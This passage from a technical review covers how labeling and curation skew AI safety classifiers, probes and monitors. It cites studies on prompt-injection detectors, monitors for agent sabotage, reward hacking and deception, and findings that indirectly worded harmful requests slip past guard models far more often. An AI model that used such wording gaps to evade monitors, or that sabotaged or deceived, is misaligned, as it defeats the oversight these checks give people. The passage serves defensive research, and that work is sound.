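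The majority vote of the remaining 104 raters differed from the label given by Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. These totals don't show whether the crowd missed harm, understood the rules differently or objected to them.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, described each DICES conversation with a list of simple facts, such as "the model changes the subject". They then used the votes to find a short set of rules that approximated each rater's labels, and compared these rules with ones fitted to the expert labels.

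Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. A classifier trained on their labels could learn to flag good refusals. Better rater training and quality checks can fix this kind of error, as well as carelessness.

Other raters marked replies unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said. The experts counted such replies as safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them. The remedy is to clarify the definition, since even perfectly attentive raters would disagree about these replies.

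Some differences between raters seemed to reflect their values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. More training or clarification would not show which group is right, so someone has to decide whose judgment the label should follow.

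Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and different values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. They also used the votes of all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so some of the patterns could come from careless rating.

In the formula for labeling errors, careless annotators do limited damage because their error rates are similar for all kinds of example. An unclear definition does more damage because it causes errors on particular kinds of example, such as replies that change the subject. When annotators disagree because their values conflict, the error rates are undefined until someone chooses whose answer counts as correct.

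In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for signs of carelessness in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that had influenced them. Among disputed test posts, 42.6% had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", somewhat more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. On these posts, people who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as people who agreed, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. This suggests that they had read the posts properly but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. The dispute disappears if both labels count as harmful, as they might for a yes-or-no safety classifier.

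### One correct label or a model of each group

One argument for a single label is that a company using a classifier to enforce a policy has to apply the same policy to everyone, and users need to know what that policy is. Röttger and colleagues call labeling under one set definition the prescriptive approach. Written guidelines let outsiders see and criticize the definition, and the developer can treat any disagreement between annotators as a sign that someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. The experiment with 200 tweets shows that detailed guidelines can work even on a subject as contested as hate speech. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) also argues that most data for training hate speech classifiers should ideally follow a prescriptive approach, though it notes that even experts in criminal law may differ.

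*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that questions of toxicity and safety often have no universally true answer, and that majority voting treats minority views as noise. Accuracy measured against the majority label then hides how badly a classifier serves the people who were outvoted. Advocates of this view want developers to keep the full distribution of votes, an approach Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. Developers can then train on soft labels or predict individual annotators' votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also groups annotators into clusters and trains a model for each cluster.

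Some evidence suggests that modeling individuals helps. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for 50 others were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100. When they gave it the average ratings of all 100 people instead, the error was 25.4 points. Part of the gain may come simply from learning that some people give higher numbers than others.

Muhumuza and colleagues had less success. They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, averaging the predictions from those outputs. All three were at least 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed, but only 58%, 58% and 55% accurate on disputed ones. Accuracy is a questionable measure here, because a classifier that correctly learned a minority's view would score lower. The clearer benefit was lower confidence in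 wrong predictions. When the classifiers were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs. If a system sends uncertain cases to a larger model, lower confidence could get more of these posts a second review.

Descriptive annotation is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative set of opinions takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. It also only postpones the choice between conflicting judgments, because the classifier must eventually flag a message or let it through. For a policy against phishing or weapons advice, a single label based on detailed guidelines seems better. Modeling groups of annotators is easier to justify for harassment and hate speech, where the harm depends partly on how the targets experience the message. A majority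 vote on a vague question is the worst combination, because it produces neither a consistent policy nor a usable survey of opinion.

### Labels for lies and sabotage

None of these studies had people label lies or sabotage by AI agents. Much of the disagreement over toxicity should matter less for those labels, because the transcript often contains facts that settle the question, such as whether an agent deleted a test or whether a reply contradicts an earlier message. A rater's politics shouldn't affect the answer much.

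The closest evidence compares more and less concrete categories. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) had two small teams of experienced annotators rate 50 comments. Agreement on toxicity, measured on a scale like kappa, was 0.27 in one team and 0.40 in the other. Agreement on profanity, which is more concrete, was 0.59 and 0.81. Even experienced annotators therefore disagreed about the vaguer category. Goyal and colleagues' larger pools also had far fewer big disagreements about profanity and threats, on under 1% of comments each.

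Annotators must still use judgment when a label depends on intent or permission. They may agree that an agent disabled a security check but disagree about whether the user's instructions allowed it, or whether it was sabotage or a clumsy repair. Strategic lies are hard to label for the same reason. Detailed guidelines can settle what counts as permission, but annotators may still lack evidence about intent.

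Annotators' expertise probably matters more than their identity. Someone who can't read code will label a subtle backdoor harmless, and a majority vote can make this worse. If 30% of annotators would notice the backdoor, at least two of three will notice it only 22% of the time, so most such transcripts will enter the training set as harmless. At least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time. If annotators have to point to the suspicious line, a second reviewer can check it, and one well-supported "yes" can outweigh the votes of two people who missed it.

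## Testing for curation effects and repairing them

Several tests can help a developer find out whether a dataset actually misled a classifier. Some use only existing data, so it makes sense to run those before paying for new examples or labels.

### Predicting the label from source and surface features

A developer can start by training a classifier on inputs that leave out the behavior, such as the source dataset, the model that wrote the reply, the text length and the number of messages. If this classifier predicts the labels well on held-out examples, a safety classifier could also score well on those examples without learning to recognize the behavior.

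In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran this test on probes that look for prompt injections in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Their data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. In the usual evaluation, the positives are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs. The positives therefore tend to occur at particular points in the conversation and to follow longer tool outputs.

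A simple classifier that used only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Probes on the activations of six models scored 0.97 to 1.00.

A high score like this means the evaluation can't rule out that the probes use position or length, but it doesn't prove that they do. A low score would rule out only the features that the developer thought to include. For example, a test based on text length and message counts would not detect that every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instructions.

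Another useful check is whether test examples have ended up in the training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, compared the text of each benchmark with the training pool. In one benchmark, 899 of 900 examples were already in the pool, and the classifier would have scored an F1 of 0.997 through memorization. None of the 520 examples in the main benchmark were in the pool. A text match can miss paraphrases and translations, so finding no matches doesn't prove that the test and training data are independent.

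### A simple text classifier on the same examples

The next test is to train a classifier that only counts words, using the same training and test examples as the guard model or probe. If the guard model or probe barely beats the word counter, the comparison gives little reason to believe that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. It might, but the test examples are too easy to show it. If it does clearly better, it uses something besides word counts, which could still be a shortcut, such as the phrasing that Wang and colleagues' probes picked up from attack collections.

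A probe's advantage over a word-based comparison can depend on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat the word-based comparison on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

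Simple classifiers can also show how much a random split overstates performance. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used data from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant in two phases. A word-based classifier that predicted which attacks would get past the assistant's defenses had an F1 of 0.821 on a random split, but only 0.457 when trained on the first phase and tested on the second. The best possible threshold for the second phase would have raised F1 to 0.654, so about half of the drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. Like a leave-one-dataset-out test, a split by date can show that a classifier fails on new data but not which feature caused the failure.

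### Matched pairs that differ only in the behavior

Matched pairs can identify the feature. Each pair has one positive and one negative example that are as similar as possible apart from the behavior. A match for the payroll email could have the same opening warning, length and layout, but remind staff never to enter their passwords after clicking a link.

Kale and Vishwanath compared each injection with what they call a clean twin, the same moment from a run of the same task without the injection. They also made a harmless look-alike by putting an innocent notice inside the attack's formatting. A third harmless version contained an instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Against the clean twins, the AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

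The ordinary probes ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they detected something about the injection. But at the default threshold, in applications they were trained on, they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions. In a deployed system, each of these false alarms would trigger a slower and more expensive check.

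If a classifier fails on matched pairs, that is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the pairs leave few other explanations. Passing rules out only shortcuts based on the features that the pairs hold constant. The pairs can also introduce a new shortcut if, for example, people wrote the harmful versions and a language model wrote the harmless ones. A classifier could then separate them by writing style, so both versions should come from the same process. Someone also needs to check that each edit made a different label correct.

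Some shortcuts are hard to test by editing text. For example, a probe might detect harm, or it might detect that the model is about to refuse. Comparing models that differ in whether they refuse the same request, as Mishra and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two.

### A random audit of dropped cases

All of these tests use examples that made it into the dataset. To find out what a filter removed, or recorded as harmless without review, someone has to label a random sample of those cases.

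Suppose an automated screen flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm misbehavior in 400 of them. Nobody has read the other 9,500. The team draws 475 of these at random, labels them and finds 10 positives:

| | Transcripts | Labeled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 10 | 200 |

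Each audited transcript represents 9,500 / 475 = 20 unflagged ones, so the 10 positives represent about 200. The screen's estimated recall is 400 / (400 + 200), or about 67%. Before the audit, its recall appeared to be 100% because it had caught every known positive.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 positives. The 95% confidence interval for the share of positives among unflagged transcripts runs from about 1.0% to 3.8%, which means between 96 and 365 missed cases and a recall between 52% and 81%. If the team labeled 1,900 transcripts instead and found 40 positives, the recall range would narrow to about 60% to 74%. Even if the team found no positives among the 475, there could plausibly be up to 60 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 87%.

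Labeling errors matter a lot when positives are rare. If reviewers mistakenly label 1% of harmless transcripts positive, nearly five of the 10 positives are probably false. Correcting for this would give an estimate of about 106 missed cases and a recall of 79%. A second reviewer should therefore check every positive. Mixing in some flagged transcripts would also help, because reviewers may read a transcript less carefully if they know the screen did not flag it.

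The team should read the 10 positives for what they have in common. If most of them open with a warning, the screen has probably removed one kind of misbehavior from the training data, which is worse than losing the same number of cases at random. Ten examples are too few to measure such a pattern, but they can show where to sample next. In HACKTRACE, for example, shortcuts were far more common among unjudged runs with an emptied test file than in a random sample of the other unjudged runs.

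Some dropped cases have no agreed label, such as the passages that Alfano and colleagues leave out when their judge is uncertain. Evaluators can put these cases back in the test and calculate the score under each reasonable definition of a positive.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) scores detectors of compromised agents under different definitions of a positive session. Its main definition counts only sessions with confirmed malicious activity and drops ambiguous ones, in which the agent used a poisoned file or tool but the rule for malicious activity didn't match. The broadest definition counts every session in which the poisoned item was present, even if the agent never touched it. Without retraining, AUROC was 0.081 to 0.179 lower under the broadest definition, partly because a detector may have had nothing to find in sessions where the item was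 untouched. The comparison shows how much a score depends on the definition, but it doesn't show which definition is right.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Multiplying each audited positive by 20 is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which gives every labeled case a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. If π_i is the probability that the team would label case i, the estimate is

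estimated positives = sum of 1/π_i over the positives found

The team labeled every flagged transcript, so each has π = 1 and a weight of 1. Unflagged transcripts had a 5% chance of being labeled, so each has a weight of 20. The weighted sum is 400 × 1 + 10 × 20 = 600.

The same weights can correct a training set. Of the 975 labeled transcripts, 410 (42%) are positive, but the estimated share among all 10,000 is only 6%. If each training example counts in proportion to its weight, the positives count as 600 examples and the negatives as 9,400. This cancels the selection formula's ratio between the rates at which the team kept harmful and harmless cases, even if that ratio varies by kind of transcript. However, 10 transcripts account for a third of the positives' total weight, so the classifier may learn their peculiarities.

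The sampling rate can vary between cases. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 unflagged transcripts scored just below the screen's threshold. The team could label 250 of these, with a weight of 2, and 225 of the remaining 9,000, with a weight of 40. If it found 70 positives near the threshold and one elsewhere, the estimate would be 70 × 2 + 1 × 40 = 180 missed cases. Sampling this way focuses the labeling where positives are likely, but finding one more positive far from the threshold would raise the estimate to 220.

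Weighting cannot correct for the absence of cases that had no chance of being selected, such as replies to requests that a guard model always blocks, or transcripts that the pipeline deleted before the audit.

Weighting also fails when the selection probabilities are wrong. Suppose the team gets its unflagged transcripts from user complaints instead of a random draw, and estimates the chance of a complaint from the topic and length of the conversation. If users are three times as likely to complain about a harmful reply as this estimate implies, the weighted count of harmful replies will be three times too high. A random draw avoids this problem because the team sets the probabilities itself.

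### Requests the model refuses and requests it answers

An accurate estimate of recall can still be misleading if a monitor mostly catches requests the model would have refused anyway. Karne therefore measured recall separately for refused and answered requests, counting a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.

The 647 harmful requests came from three benchmarks, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request had an indirect version that only implied the aim, a direct version that stated it plainly and a blunt version that spelled it out. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, while 298 were direct and 335 were blunt. These benchmarks therefore contain very few of the indirect requests that models are most likely to answer.

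Two annotators checked 100 sets, each with an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording of a request. They judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of the sets. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%, but ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% by chance. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

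Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one answer that would have been harmful as a reply to the original request. So softening the wording usually didn't make the request harmless.

The table shows how often each monitor caught the indirect versions at a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts:

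| Monitor | Caught, if the model refused | Caught, if the model answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard was close to 1 for indirect requests and 2.0 for the direct versions. When Karne repeated the experiment on the four text guards with Qwen3-32B as the monitored model, the ratios for indirect requests were between 1.0 and 3.4.

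The model may refuse the worst requests, which may also be the easiest for monitors to detect. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four text guards combined, the ratio was above 1 in every category (1.13 to 1.88). Severity could still vary within a category, so the rewordings are a better comparison, because each request serves as its own control. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests in indirect wording and 94% in blunt wording, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59% and 76%.

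Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. After adding the average activation difference between blunt and indirect versions, the guard flagged 100% of answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as evidence of harm, though this experiment covered only one guard.

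Adding more monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording. All seven monitors together missed 184 when their combined false-positive rate was held to 1%.

### Training on matched wordings

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, of which the model had answered 105 in indirect wording. The training sets differed in which wordings they included and in which harmless prompts accompanied them. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts:

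| Added training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
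| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 1.6–2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings, plus reworded harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

One cell shows a range because the paper gives two different figures. Every training set with harmful requests in their original wording also included ordinary harmless prompts.

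The guard had the highest recall when only the harmful requests in its training data came in three wordings, but it then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Nearly all the indirectly worded requests in its training data were harmful. The same model wrote both the rewordings and the indirect test prompts, so the guard may also have learned to recognize that model's style. Style can't explain the whole gain, however, because recall on persuasion attacks from a separate benchmark rose from 8% to 58%.

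Rewording harmless prompts in the same three ways removed most of the false alarms. The same wordings and writing styles now appeared with both labels, so neither could predict the label. Recall on answered requests was still 89%, compared with 24% before training.

After training, the guard flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, up from 0.4%. Training on the original wordings raised the figure even more, so the matched wordings weren't the cause. Karne reduced the rate to 4.8% by adding reworded versions of such prompts and penalizing changes to the guard's earlier scores on harmless examples, but recall on the persuasion attacks then fell from 36% to 23%.

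Loosening the original Qwen3Guard's threshold achieves some of the same gains without further training. When it flags 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, its recall on the 24 other test sets rises to 53%, close to the 55% from training on both kinds of reworded requests, and it flags only 1.6% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. But its recall on the answered indirect requests reaches only 45%, so the advantage of training is large on the kind of wording it was designed for and modest elsewhere.

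The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 90%. False alarms on alarming words also rose more, from 1.6% to 29.6%, or to 13.3% with the additional harmless examples and the penalty.

### When hard negatives create a new shortcut

The OR-Bench rows show how a reasonable repair can go wrong. Karne added 1,350 prompts from this benchmark, which collects harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Developers often use such hard negatives to reduce false alarms. But many of these prompts are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, much like persuasive attacks, and all of them are labeled "safe".

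When the harmful examples were in their original wording, nothing in the training data contradicted this pattern. Recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasion attacks. When the training data also included the matched wordings, recall on the held-out requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the persuasion attacks fell from 36% to about 4%. A developer who tested only on the held-out requests would have missed this drop.

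Hard negatives can also reduce false positives on one kind of harmless text and not on another. Hashmi and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data from NotInject, a set of 339 prompts containing words typical of attacks. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 65.2% to 0.6%, while F1 on a separate collection of attacks fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Because the added examples and the test came from the same small benchmark, the result doesn't show how the detector would treat other harmless text.

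*PIDS-Bench* tests for curation effects by separating harmless prompts written for the benchmark from prompts about security taken from public collections. Adding hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark but left many on the public ones, and adding more of the same kind didn't close the gap. No threshold gave any of the benchmark's own detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Hard negatives from those public collections might help, but *PIDS-Bench* didn't try them.

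Kale and Vishwanath had more success because they matched the added examples to particular shortcuts. They added clean twins and harmless look-alikes as negatives, and attacks without the usual formatting as positives. In familiar applications, the median share of clean twins flagged was 17%, compared with 80% for the ordinary probes, and the median share of look-alikes flagged was 11%, compared with 98%. Some of the improvement on clean twins came from a different way of fitting the probe, which alone lowered the share flagged from 80% to 59%.

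They also tested each addition separately, using the new method throughout. Adding only clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12%, but the share of twins flagged fell only to 37%. Adding harmless moments from other points in the conversation reduced the share of twins flagged only to 45%, so both the matching and the added harmless data mattered.

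In unfamiliar applications, the repaired probes flagged 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but they flagged only 58% of the attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes. The repaired probes' scores were lower overall in these applications, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed attacks.

Developers can also include matched data in the original training set instead of adding it later as a repair. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, has harmless counterparts for every harmful subcategory. If a developer can't retrain a guard, component masking can sometimes weaken a known shortcut, as Feng and colleagues showed.

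### Records of how each label was made

Many of these tests and repairs need information that developers often throw away. To check whether the source predicts the label, a developer needs to know the source of every example. To weight an audit, the team needs to know each case's chance of selection. A record for the payroll email could look like this:

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Written by an attacking agent; one of 12 related variants |
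| Reply | Written by the monitored model, without an instruction to comply |
| Label | Harmful, by two of three annotators |
| Definition | Version 4 of the phishing guidelines |
| Text the annotators read | The whole conversation |
| Selection | Passed by the screen, then drawn in a random audit |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 |

The list of related variants would help the developer keep them together in either the training data or the test data. The individual votes and the guideline version would let the developer relabel the affected examples after a policy change.

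Counts of each kind of example are useful too. *OwlSight* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, reports them for its training data. The sabotage data include 500 examples each of successful attempts, failed attempts, hard negatives and ordinary negatives. The reward hacking data include 527 successful attempts but only 89 failed ones. The deception data include 518 positives, 786 ordinary negatives and only 44 hard negatives, which shows readers where the monitor might have learned a shortcut. *OwlSight* also lists common reasons for rejecting examples, such as low confidence from the judge or too little evidence that the model knew the truth.

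The records should cover cases that received no label. Lyu and Rahmani keep exclusion records for pairs of replies that their rules couldn't rank. Such records can show that the unlabeled cases have something in common, as the unreadable outputs in their test did.

Lyu and Rahmani also store enough about each label for anyone to recompute it without rerunning the judge. Recomputing a label from a mistaken answer gives the same wrong label, so people need to check a random sample of the judge's answers, including those behind labels that nobody has disputed.
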